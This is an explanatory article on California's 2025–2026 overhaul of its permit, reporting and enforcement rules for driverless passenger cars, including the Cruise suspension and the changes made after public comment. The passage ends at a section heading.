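# California DMV's 2025 overhaul of its rules for driverless passenger cars

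## California's driverless car rules before April 2025

In April 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed to rewrite its rules for testing driverless vehicles on public roads and offering them to the public. For passenger cars, the package changed how companies get permits, what they must do for police and fire crews, what data they report and what the DMV can do when something goes wrong. The rules became law on 28 April 2026, after two revisions, and the DMV announced them that day in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

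### The statute and the three permits

California's earlier rules were based on a 2012 statute, Senate Bill 1298, which added section 38750 to the state's Vehicle Code. It directed the DMV to adopt whatever rules it found necessary for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles, with or without a driver inside. The DMV did this in stages. According to the California DMV's *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles*, rules for testing with a driver took effect on 16 September 2014, and rules for driverless testing and for public use followed on 2 April 2018. Rules for light delivery vehicles were approved on 16 December 2019.

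Under these rules, the "manufacturer" was the company that developed the driving system and held the DMV permit, whether or not it built the car. Only light-duty vehicles qualified, a class that includes ordinary cars and robotaxis with a gross vehicle weight rating (maximum loaded weight) of 10,000 pounds or less. The rules covered Level 3 and above on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and excluded driver-assistance features that need a person's constant attention. A Level 3 car drives itself, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no person as long as it stays within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that the company designed the system for and the DMV permits it to run in. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

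A drivered testing permit let a manufacturer test on public roads with a human safety driver in the car. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the company had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages and first test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resembled the roads it meant to use. Members of the public could ride along, but the company could not charge them.

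A driverless testing permit allowed manufacturers to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. A later edition of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the conditions. The car had to be Level 4 or 5 and have a communication link to a remote operator, a licensed person elsewhere who monitored the car and could speak to its passengers. The manufacturer had to notify local authorities in writing of the roads, the hours and the number of vehicles, but the rules gave cities no power to refuse. It also had to write and publish a law enforcement interaction plan, which told police, fire and medical crews how to reach the remote operator, how to tell whether the car was driving itself and how to get it off the road. The 2025 package renamed this the first responder interaction plan.

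The deployment permit allowed a manufacturer to operate its vehicles for the public after testing. Much of the application consisted of the manufacturer's own certifications that it had designed the system to obey traffic law, that each car stored at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and that it had concluded from its tests that the vehicles were safe. The manufacturer also summarized its test miles, methods and collisions, and the DMV had to be satisfied with that testing before it approved the permit. The rules set no minimum test mileage, and the permit had no expiry date.

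During the 2019 rulemaking, California's AAA motoring clubs told the DMV that they could not see what data or criteria it used to decide on permits. The DMV replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the delivery-vehicle rules that it reviewed every application thoroughly against the regulations. It also conceded that it could not analyze the results of manufacturers' off-road tests, because manufacturers did not have to submit them.

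The same document gives permit counts from about sixteen months after driverless testing became legal. The later figures come from the California DMV's (2025) notice of its April 2025 proposal.

| Permit | Driver's seat | Paid passenger rides | Holders, mid-2019 | Holders, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | Safety driver | No | 62 | 31 |
| Driverless testing | Empty | No | 1 | 6 |
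| Deployment | Empty, or a human driver in a Level 3 car | Yes, with a second state permission | 0 | 3 |

A company could hold more than one permit, so adding the columns does not give the number of companies. The number of firms testing with safety drivers had halved, and a few had gone on to remove the driver.

The second permission comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers, while the DMV decides whether its vehicles may use the roads and under what conditions. The commission's requirements are separate, and the DMV's 2026 rules did not change them, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. However, San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) called the two agencies' jurisdiction "overlapping". The city was then fighting the commission over the expansion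 of a service whose cars the DMV had approved.

### Collisions, disengagements and tickets

Manufacturers had to report collisions and disengagements to the DMV, but only those that occurred during testing. They had 10 days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, and they reported disengagements once a year. A disengagement is any switch out of autonomous mode during testing, even a routine or precautionary one, but manufacturers had to report only those where the system detected a failure or safety required someone to take over. For each reported disengagement, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language and who or what initiated the switch. They also reported each vehicle's monthly test mileage.

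The DMV said this design followed 2013 advice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle design and safety defects. NHTSA suggested that states collect data on crashes and on failures that prompt a driver to take control.

Neither duty applied to cars that a manufacturer ran under a deployment permit. Companies kept sending the DMV crash data anyway, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. NHTSA had also separately required crash reports since 2021.

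The old rules did not require a report when a driverless car stopped in an active traffic lane and could not continue without manual intervention, which the DMV now calls a vehicle immobilization. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV learned of these events only from social media and the news. San Francisco officials had been trying to count them. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority described to the Public Utilities Commission a series of 911 calls about stopped or erratic cars. Some of the stops had lasted minutes and others hours. The authority thought the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

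The DMV had earlier taken a narrow view of what data it needed. In 2019 the transport agencies of San Francisco and Los Angeles asked it to make companies record where, when and for how long delivery vehicles stopped at the curb. The DMV declined, saying such data did not relate to its task of assessing the safety of the driving systems. Under that view of its task, the DMV also had little reason to count cars that stalled without hitting anyone.

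It was also unclear how police could ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Such a ticket goes to a person, who pays the fine and can eventually lose a license. If a safety driver was aboard, police could cite that person, because the rules made the test driver responsible for obeying traffic law even while the system was driving. A driverless car had nobody at the roadside to cite. State law did define its "operator" as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage", according to wording reproduced in an amended text of the California Legislature's *AB1777*. But the DMV's rules contained no procedure for citing that person or the company. They required only that the interaction plan explain where an officer could find the registration and insurance papers after a violation. As late as August 2024, the DMV acknowledged "open questions" about the power of police to cite autonomous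 vehicles for moving violations.

### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, put the DMV's enforcement powers to their hardest test in 2023. On 10 August the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid services around the clock throughout San Francisco. The next day nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic in all directions. Within about a week, a fire engine responding to an emergency hit a Cruise car in an intersection and injured the car's passenger.

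The DMV responded by asking Cruise to cut its active fleet by half while the agency investigated, according to a DMV statement that the news site Mission Local printed in full. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

The collision that ended the service happened on 2 October. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), another vehicle struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets at about 9:30 p.m. and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

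Cruise representatives met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the following day. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company disclosed that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October, eleven days after the collision. The car had been running under Cruise's deployment permit, so Cruise was not even required to report the collision within ten days.

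On 24 October the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits with immediate effect. It suspended the deployment permit on two regulatory grounds: the vehicles, judged by their performance, were not safe for the public's operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles "effectively and timely". A companion order from the California DMV (2023) suspended the driverless testing permit. No test vehicle had been involved, but the DMV reasoned that cars under that permit might share the same fault. It found that their continued operation and Cruise's silence at the meeting both posed an unreasonable risk to the public.

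The suspensions had no fixed length. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and asking for a hearing would not put its cars back on the road in the meantime. Its permit to test cars with a driver stayed in force, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED reported that the Public Utilities Commission separately suspended the company's permission to carry passengers. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi service. The Assembly paper describes the deployment permit as "revoked", but the DMV's orders suspended it, so Cruise could still have regained it.

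The regulations gave the DMV almost no options between a request like the one it made in August and orders like those it issued in October. It could suspend or revoke a permit, and one clause let it limit a suspension to vehicles under an open federal recall. It could also take away some of a company's permits and leave another in place, as it did in October. It had no formal power to cap a fleet, shorten its hours or shrink its territory, so it needed Cruise's consent to halve the company's fleet. The DMV seldom used the powers it did have. The Assembly paper lists only one other manufacturer that faced action, Pony.ai. That company lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, and it later returned to testing only with a safety driver.

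The DMV's explanation for the intermediate sanctions in the 2025 package is general. Its April 2025 notice asked for "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that do not call for a full suspension or revocation, and that passage does not name Cruise. The Assembly paper explicitly connects the sanctions to this episode, observing that the new powers mirror the voluntary fleet cut. That seems right, but the precedent is the run of blocked streets in August. The October collision is poor evidence for milder tools, since the DMV judged at the time that it required a suspension.

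### From the workshops to the 2024 draft

The DMV began the rewrite before the Cruise collision, starting with trucks. It held public workshops with the Highway Patrol on 27 January and 14 July 2023 about the safety, economic and workforce effects of heavy autonomous vehicles. Two later roundtables with first responders dealt more directly with passenger cars. The first, for the San Francisco Bay Area, was on 14 September, less than three weeks before the collision, and the second was in San Diego on 3 November. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2025 proposal, the DMV attributes the expanded first responder interaction plan partly to what it heard at those roundtables and partly to industry guidance.

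On 30 August 2024 the DMV published an informal draft and invited comments until 14 October. Its press release, *DMV Seeks Input on California's First-Ever Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024), led with trucks and put the passenger-car changes in a subheading, but the draft already outlined most of the later passenger-car package. A manufacturer would have to hold the permits in order, starting with the one for testing with a safety driver. Each application would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer would also report disengagements, immobilizations and hard braking every month. The DMV would gain the power to restrict a permit by fleet size, hours or area. It could also demand preliminary information about an incident within 24 to 72 hours, a deadline that the old deployment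 rules did not include.

Other parts of the draft were unfinished. It required a minimum amount of testing before a company could move to the next stage, but the DMV had written the minimum as "X number of miles" and asked the public what X should be. The DMV also hadn't decided how to handle traffic tickets, and said only that it expected further discussion.

In 2024, the Legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The bill let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car broke a traffic law, and it added duties towards emergency crews. The DMV was already drafting new rules, and its formal proposal of April 2025 included both that draft and the rules needed to carry out the bill.

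## The April 2025 draft

The DMV published its formal proposal on 25 April 2025, took written comments until 9 June and scheduled a public hearing in San Francisco for 10 June. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contains the new testing rules, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contains the rules for public service.

### Permits and test miles

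According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load* (2025), the earlier rules let a company apply for a deployment permit without ever having held a testing permit. The draft no longer allowed this. The California DMV (2025) said in its press release that the phased process would apply to applications received after the rules took effect, and that it would hold companies to strict safety requirements suited to their technology and operating conditions.

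A new robotaxi company would start with a drivered testing permit, which cost $3,600 for up to ten cars and 20 safety drivers and covered any public road in California. The draft would shorten testing permits from two years to one. The California DMV wrote in its statement of reasons that it wanted more frequent contact with companies, and that ordinary vehicle registration is also annual.

Before applying for a driverless testing permit, a company would have to test its cars for 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, throughout the operational design domain where it meant to remove the driver. It would report the disengagements, collisions and hard braking from that testing, with their causes and any remedies. After another 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, it could apply for a deployment permit, which would still have no expiry date. A later expansion, such as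 a new area or longer hours, would require 25,000 more test miles. For heavy trucks, the DMV proposed 500,000 miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 could be driven outside California.

The draft required a safety case in each of the three applications and in the yearly renewals of testing permits. It listed 14 subjects for the safety case to cover, including test methods, maintenance and cybersecurity. Four of the subjects, including remote operations and misuse by passengers, did not apply to testing with a safety driver. The company also had to send the DMV any material change within ten business days.

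The DMV took this list from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, and wrote that the approach "preserves the self-certification model" while letting the DMV review how each company approaches safety. When a company applied, the DMV planned to check that its safety case was complete, though a complete safety case can still contain a bad argument. It also planned to consult the safety case again after incidents. For deployment, the draft also required the company to explain why its evidence showed that the cars posed no unreasonable risk, and the testing had to satisfy the DMV of this.

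The requirement of 50,000 miles per stage was modest. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a stage in 25 days. The DMV did not explain in its April 2025 notice how it had arrived at 50,000 miles.

A clean record over 50,000 miles is weak evidence about rare events. If collisions happen at random, at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving 50,000 miles without one is e^(−50,000r). That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/50,000, or one collision per 16,700 miles. A clean record therefore rules out higher rates than that with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out lower ones.

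Human drivers do much better than one collision per 16,700 miles. NHTSA's national figures for 2023 imply roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 vehicle miles and one death per 80 million. The crash comparison is rough, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and police never hear of many minor ones. Using these figures, a company would need about 1.5 million miles without a crash to show with the same confidence that its cars match that crash rate. The 20-car fleet would take two years to drive that far. To show that its cars match the death rate, the company would need 240 million miles without a death, which would take the same fleet about 330 years.

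The test miles are more useful for finding common faults. A fault that occurs every 5,000 miles on average would probably appear about ten times in a stage, but one that occurs every 50,000 miles has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. In the first stage, the safety driver also prevents some collisions, so the record of disengagements matters more than the collision count. The draft set no maximum for either and did not require a company to drive all the miles on one version of its software.

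### First responders

Two of the draft's emergency deadlines come from Assembly Bill 1777, whose text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). From 1 July 2026, the bill requires companies that run cars without a human operator on board to keep a free emergency phone line and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a person within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilize it, move it as directed or let the official move it.

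An emergency geofencing message is an electronic order from emergency officials to a company to keep its fleet out of an area. Within two minutes of receiving one, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, but the bill sets no deadline for all the cars to be out.

The DMV copied these limits into its draft but went further than AB 1777 in two places. The bill gives police and firefighters access to a car's manual override if the car has one, while the draft required every driverless car to have one. The bill also has an official set an initial duration for the closed area, which can be extended, while the draft kept the area closed until the agency that closed it gave the all-clear.

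The draft also included duties that were not in the bill. To get a driverless testing permit, a company had to certify that its system recognizes every type of emergency vehicle in the operating area. It had to describe the distances and positions at which the system recognizes them, whether the system relies on sight, sound or both, and how many tests it had run. It also had to explain how its cars avoid blocking emergency vehicles and obey people directing traffic. These duties were mostly to describe the system, and the draft set no minimum detection distance or pass rate.

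The draft added practical detail to the first responder interaction plan. The plan would have to tell crews where they could safely cut into the car, how to disconnect its power, how to find out whether anyone was inside, and how to clear the car from the road if they could not reach the company. Companies would review the plan at least every quarter instead of every year, and give it to local agencies at least ten business days before driverless testing began. They would also have to offer regular training and tell the DMV which agencies had received it. The DMV said it wanted continuing communication and coordination with first responders.

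The draft also split the old job of "remote operator" in two. A remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate the car from a distance, whereas a remote assistant only advises it, gives it new goals or tells it to come to a safe stop. The DMV called these roles critical to safe driverless operation. Companies would have to name everyone in these roles to the DMV, which would issue each person a permit.

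### Reports to the DMV

The draft replaced the annual disengagement report with a set of mostly monthly reports, and it extended mandatory reporting to deployed cars.

| Report | Permits covered | What a company had to report | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | All | Crashes covered by NHTSA's reporting order | On NHTSA's timetable |
| Disengagements | Both testing permits | Most switches out of autonomous mode; for driverless cars, also a list of specific incidents | Monthly |
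| Immobilizations | Driverless testing and deployment | Stops in an active lane that needed retrieval or manual intervention | Monthly |
| Hard braking | Both testing permits | Braking at 0.5g or more, with a drop of 7 mph in one second | Monthly |
| System failures | Deployment | Malfunctions that stopped the system from driving reliably | Monthly |

After a collision, companies would send the DMV the full report they already had to file with NHTSA. If NHTSA withdrew its reporting order, California would apply its own deadlines of 24 hours after a collision that caused injury or death and ten days after one that caused only property damage.

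Companies would have to report a disengagement even if the safety driver took over only because it seemed appropriate. They could no longer leave out an event on the grounds that a simulation predicted no crash would have followed, though they could omit planned tests and switches to manual control at the edge of their mapped territory. The incidents to be reported for driverless cars included blocking a fire station, stopping on railroad tracks and several of a company's cars obstructing the same road. The DMV later replaced disengagement reports with system-failure reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

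The California DMV said it proposed the immobilization report because it began to hear in 2021 and 2022 of driverless cars stopped in the road. It wanted to learn what was causing the stops and make the information public. Each report would have to give the car's location, how many minutes it was stopped and how someone cleared it. The draft set no minimum duration. It was also unclear whether companies had to report stops that a remote assistant resolved. In explaining the requirement, the DMV described counting cars that the company had to retrieve, but the draft's list of ways to clear a lane included a command from a remote assistant.

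The braking threshold had two parts, deceleration of 0.5g and a 7 mph drop in speed. Braking at 0.5g slows a car by about 11 mph every second, so a 7 mph drop takes roughly two-thirds of a second, which filters out very brief jolts. Companies also had to say what the car had braked for. One option was "no recognized object", which would let the DMV count how often cars braked for nothing.

The DMV said the additional data would increase public transparency and help it coordinate with local governments. Companies could redact confidential business information if they justified each redaction.

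The California DMV estimated that data reporting would cost manufacturers $5.8 million in the first year and $6.8 million in each following year. These figures leave out the cost of test miles, emergency phone staff and training. The DMV put the cost to the state at $2.4 million in the first year and $2.2 million in each following year.

### Enforcement

Under AB 1777, police can issue a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate, and it carries no fine. While the bill was before the Legislature, the Judicial Council of California (2024) warned that traffic-court penalties were meant for individuals, not companies. Courts also worried that they might take action over an unpaid or unanswered ticket before the manufacturer had seen it.

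The company itself must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, a limit set by the bill, which also allows the DMV to choose a different one. The DMV proposed 24 hours for notices that an officer marks for priority review because the car's driving appeared dangerous. The DMV said it wanted to learn of alleged violations so that it could investigate them and raise them with the company.

Critics complained that AB 1777 does not specify what happens after a notice, or what happens if a company fails to report one, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The draft partly addressed these complaints. After a notice, the DMV could demand the car's sensor data and its audio and video of the stop, and could then restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. Failing to report a notice would break the rules, so the DMV could act on that too. Under the bill, however, a notice creates no presumption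 that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice.

The draft gave the DMV two ways to demand information about an incident:

- **Preliminary Information Notice:** The company had 72 hours to answer, or less after a death, a serious injury or a sign of imminent hazard. A credible report from the public or on a "publicly accessible" platform was enough for the DMV to send one.
- **Request for Information:** The company had ten business days to provide a fuller account. The DMV could ask for every similar incident, the software version, video and any steps taken to prevent a repeat.

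Companies could ask for more time in either case. Those that failed to answer could lose their permits. These deadlines would have only partly helped the DMV in the Cruise case, because it learned from another agency that the car had moved a second time.

The draft let the DMV restrict a company's permit without suspending it. The DMV could reduce the company's fleet, hours or operating area, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a human in the car again. An earlier version of AB 1777 included similar powers, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis, but the enacted text did not. A company could have a restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it had fixed the problem. The draft set no deadline for the DMV's decision.

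One clause on deployment permits fit this scheme poorly because it required a company to "cease all further deployments of affected autonomous vehicles" after a restriction, as well as after a suspension or revocation. If "affected" meant every car under the permit, even a restriction on night driving would have taken the whole fleet off the road.

The DMV normally had to give 30 days' notice before it restricted a deployment permit. It could act immediately if it found an "imminent hazard", meaning there was a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless it stepped in before finishing its investigation. The company could then ask for a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but the restriction stayed in force in the meantime.

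The same test would apply to immediate suspensions based on how the cars drove. The draft replaced the wording that the DMV had used against Cruise, "not safe for the public's operation", with "imminent hazard", which the DMV said matched federal thresholds. An imminent hazard looks harder to prove, although the definition also covers making a severe injury worse, which a car could do by continuing to drive with a pedestrian underneath it.

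## Public comments and the two revisions, June 2025 to February 2026

The DMV took public comments on the package three times, first from 25 April to 9 June 2025, with a hearing on 10 June. It then revised the text twice and took comments on each revision, from 3 to 18 December 2025 and from 21 January to 5 February 2026. Both revisions kept the three permits, the 50,000 test miles per stage and the power to restrict a permit. Most of the changes followed requests from companies. Some only made a rule clearer, but others reduced what the DMV would learn about the cars.

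According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, privacy and consumer advocates attended the hearing, but the DMV's final statement of reasons does not list any among the speakers. It lists 28 speakers from companies and business groups, one from the Contra Costa Transportation Authority and one from the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance.

The 80 written comments came from a wider group. San Francisco's municipal transportation agency commented jointly with the city's police and fire departments. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation, Teamsters California and Consumer Attorneys of California also commented. The Lighthouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the United Spinal Association supported the rules. The DMV thanked general supporters without replying in detail, and it left about twenty letters of general opposition from members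 of the public unanswered.

### Disengagements, system failures and stalled cars

Companies objected strongly to the monthly disengagement reports. Nuro, which develops driving systems, argued that many disengagements have nothing to do with safety and that reporting them all would swamp both the companies and the DMV with low-value data. Tesla said the expanded reports could misrepresent how its vehicles perform. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, warned that the count could discourage safety drivers from stepping in. This objection is serious because a company that wants a low count has a reason to tell its drivers to wait.

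Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted the DMV to keep monthly disengagement reports and opposed any cut in the data. It also asked for mileage by vehicle model and software version. The DMV agreed with the companies on disengagements and told Nuro that it would collect the software version only when a company adds vehicles to a testing permit.

The California DMV replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures for tests with a safety driver and reports of immobilizations for driverless cars. A company now reports a safety driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. If a car with working sensors and software began to turn across a cyclist's path and the driver grabbed the wheel, the April draft would have counted that as a disengagement. Under the final text, the company reports it only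 if it classifies the misjudgment as a malfunction.

The final text is narrower than both the draft and the rules in force before 2025, which covered takeovers needed for safety. The DMV said the new report would reflect "actual performance issues", but a turn into a cyclist's path is also a performance issue. This narrowing appears to lose more information than any other change in the package, even though the old counts were a poor way to compare companies.

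The DMV narrowed the immobilization report to driverless cars and specified that "manual intervention" means that a person drives the car or, if the car has no manual controls, that a remote driver supports it. The April draft was ambiguous about whether the report covered stops that a remote assistant resolves with advice. The new definition seems to exclude them.

The DMV dropped the April list of reportable incidents for driverless cars along with the disengagement reports. The truck developer Aurora had complained that triggers such as "blocking" an emergency vehicle were subjective. Without the list, a company does not have to file a monthly report on a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for two minutes and then drives away by itself.

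Waymo wanted an immobilization to count as over once a person starts driving the car. The DMV agreed that this was clearer but still required companies to report when the car cleared the lane, which matters more to the traffic behind it. The DMV also added the road's speed limit and several other details to what companies must report.

The final reporting schedule for passenger cars looks like this:

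| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Collisions | NHTSA's timetable | NHTSA's timetable | NHTSA's timetable |

Waymo had asked for quarterly reports during testing as well. The DMV refused because it wanted nearly current data while companies were still developing their systems. It gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect to begin the new testing reports, although Waymo had asked for at least six months. After Nuro and others raised privacy concerns, the DMV let manufacturers leave the exact time, location and vehicle identification number out of reports on privately owned cars.

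Waymo also proposed that experienced companies compare their rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and police-reported collisions with those of human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements and hard braking. The DMV called the idea "compelling" but rejected it because only large fleets drive enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It also said the method would be too slow for its oversight. Both objections are sound, but neither rules out adding the comparison for companies with large enough fleets.

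The DMV limited collision reports to crashes in California and tied them to the June 2025 version of NHTSA's reporting order, replacing the separate state deadlines in the April draft. That version will continue to apply in California if NHTSA withdraws the order, so the DMV will still receive the reports.

Cost was a common complaint. Waymo expected the April draft to cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, and the robotaxi company Zoox estimated the industry-wide cost at more than $50 million. In its replies to the two companies, the DMV pointed to the reports and paperwork it had cut, but it did not reconcile their figures with its own much lower estimate for data reporting.

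### The hard-braking test

Waymo asked the DMV to raise the draft's braking threshold from 0.5g to 8 m/s², or about 0.8g, and to count only braking on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph. Waymo said these changes could remove more than 98% of the reports. The DMV accepted the speed-limit condition but refused the higher threshold, which it said would exclude many safety-relevant conflicts.

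Under the final test, a company reports a braking event if:

- the car's speed falls by at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph);
- the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² (about 0.51g) for at least 0.5 seconds; and
- the road has a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

If a car brakes at a constant rate, the speed it loses is the deceleration multiplied by the time. Braking at 6 m/s² for 0.5 seconds slows the car by 3 m/s, which just qualifies. At 5.5 m/s², the car loses only 2.75 m/s in half a second, so it must brake for about 0.55 seconds to qualify. At 8 m/s², it loses 3 m/s in 0.375 seconds but must keep braking hard for the full half second.

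The first two conditions are close to the April test, although they exclude some very short, sharp braking. The third excludes far more, because no stop on a street with a 25 mph limit counts, however hard the car brakes. For example, a car that makes an emergency stop from 25 mph at 8 m/s² loses 11.2 m/s in 1.4 seconds, well beyond both physical thresholds, but the company does not report the stop if it happens on such a street.

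The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. This reasoning fits a car that brakes for nothing and gets hit from behind better than it fits a car that detects a pedestrian late, which is also dangerous on slow streets. In the same package, the DMV kept most heavy trucks off local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, except on direct routes between certain facilities, citing the complexity of residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores. Companies can test robotaxis on those streets without filing any braking reports.

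The rest of the report became easier to produce and compare. Companies no longer have to explain in permit applications what caused each braking event and how they remedied it. They still have to give the distance to the object and the closing speed, which Waymo wanted to drop, and they list the types of object the system recognized.

### Permits and the safety case

Tesla and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), a trade group, opposed fixed mileage minimums. Tesla argued that mileage is too simple a measure of readiness because some driving environments are much harder than others. The DMV kept the 50,000-mile minimum and said it had based the figure on test data from companies that had already received driverless testing permits. It did not include those data in its replies, so commenters could not check the figure. The DMV agreed that mileage alone does not show safety and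 said it would consider mileage along with the safety case and the operating data.

Tesla also asked to count miles driven in other states. The DMV allowed this only for heavy trucks. It confirmed to Wayve, a developer of AI driving systems, that a company can combine miles from all vehicles with the same driving system, even if they are different models. For vehicles designed for low speeds, the minimum is 10,000 miles.

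Volkswagen asked the DMV to require the extra 25,000 miles only for material changes to a permit. The DMV separated administrative changes, such as an updated list of vehicles, from changes to the operating area or the system's capabilities. It told Wayve that most software updates would not need a new application. AVIA, Waymo and others objected to yearly renewals of testing permits, and Zoox asked for a five-year term. The DMV kept the existing term of two years.

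A group of transport agencies, including the Contra Costa and Napa Valley transportation authorities, wanted an exception for small driverless shuttles that are too heavy to count as light-duty vehicles. The DMV agreed to let vehicles under 14,001 pounds carry up to 15 people, including an attendant, if a public body or private university runs or partners in the service.

The California DMV changed the safety case requirement in both revisions. The April draft called for a completed safety case with supporting evidence. The first revision asked for a comprehensive description of a "completed" safety case. The second dropped the word "completed" because companies keep revising their safety cases as their systems change. Companies now describe how their evidence supports the case, but they do not have to submit all of the evidence.

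Waymo objected to the term "safety case," arguing that a safety case consists of detailed claims and proprietary evidence and that a summary should be called something else. The DMV kept the term, but Waymo had a point, because the DMV receives a description of the argument. The first revision listed in the California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025) lets outside experts help review it. Experts could spot a gap in the reasoning from a description, but they would need the underlying data to tell whether the tests support the reasoning. The value of their review will therefore depend on how often the DMV requests more information, which it can do under the rules.

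The DMV also dropped the requirement that companies send it material changes to the safety case within ten business days. Companies said they did not know which changes were "material". The DMV could have defined the word, as it did for changes to the first responder plan when Volkswagen asked. It will now receive a new description only with an application or when it requests one. Deployment permits do not expire, so a description could go years without an update.

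Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted minimum performance standards, including a "vision test" to check that a car can detect objects. The DMV declined to set specific technical standards and said companies must show this ability through their safety cases. Tesla asked how long reviews would take, but the DMV would not commit to a deadline because applications differ too much.

### First responders and the limits of state authority

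Zoox objected most strongly to the mandatory manual override, because it designed its robotaxi without manual controls. It said that adding an override would create security risks and could force its fleet off the road, and that the draft went beyond AB 1777. The California DMV agreed and limited the override requirements to cars that have one. The change follows the bill, but crews who cannot reach the company may have no way to drive a stalled Zoox car out of the road.

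Companies also argued more broadly that NHTSA, not the states, has authority over vehicle design. Waymo said that the draft's requirement for extra cabin indicators, showing more than whether the system was driving, would conflict with federal law and take years of redesign. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation said that separate state equipment rules would fragment vehicle design. The DMV accepted that it should not encroach on NHTSA's authority and cut the indicator requirement back to what state law requires.

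The DMV left equipment to federal regulators except where state law already required it. It kept the indicator that shows when the system is driving and the recorder for sensor data from before a collision. It also kept open federal recalls as a ground for immediate suspension, although Waymo had asked it to remove that ground and said it conflicted with federal law.

Nuro, Volkswagen and Zoox said that a system should not have to recognize every type of emergency vehicle that local agencies use. Nuro suggested that it should recognize lights and sirens instead. The final text requires companies to certify that their systems are designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles as the Vehicle Code requires. This standard is more workable, but the DMV also deleted a requirement that companies describe detection distances, the senses the system uses and the number of tests. That information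 would have given the DMV some basis for judging the certification.

The DMV also dropped a requirement that companies state how quickly they could retrieve a stopped car, how many people they had to do it, and where those people were. Waymo said these details were commercially sensitive and changed too often. The DMV can still ask about particular incidents, but it will not know in advance whether a company has enough staff to clear several cars at once.

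Companies will review their first responder plans once a year instead of quarterly. They had argued that frequent new versions could leave crews unsure which instructions applied, and the DMV agreed. Local agencies receive the plan when a company applies for a driverless testing permit or for a major change to that permit. Later revisions go only to the DMV and the Highway Patrol, so a local fire department may have to check the company's website for the latest version. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety asked for one protocol for all companies' cars. The DMV said it supported the idea but did not require it.

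Remote assistants no longer need individual permits. The DMV reasoned that their driving records matter less because they only advise the car. It also thought frequent staff changes would make permits a burden. Companies must instead keep records of the assistants' licenses and training. Waymo wanted the same change for remote drivers, but the DMV refused because those drivers can control the car themselves.

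For emergency geofencing messages, the DMV returned to the wording of AB 1777, so the emergency official sets how long a closure lasts. Nuro also asked for one statewide system for sending the messages. The DMV declined because police and fire agencies share information in different ways and a common system would be expensive.

### Notices and demands for information

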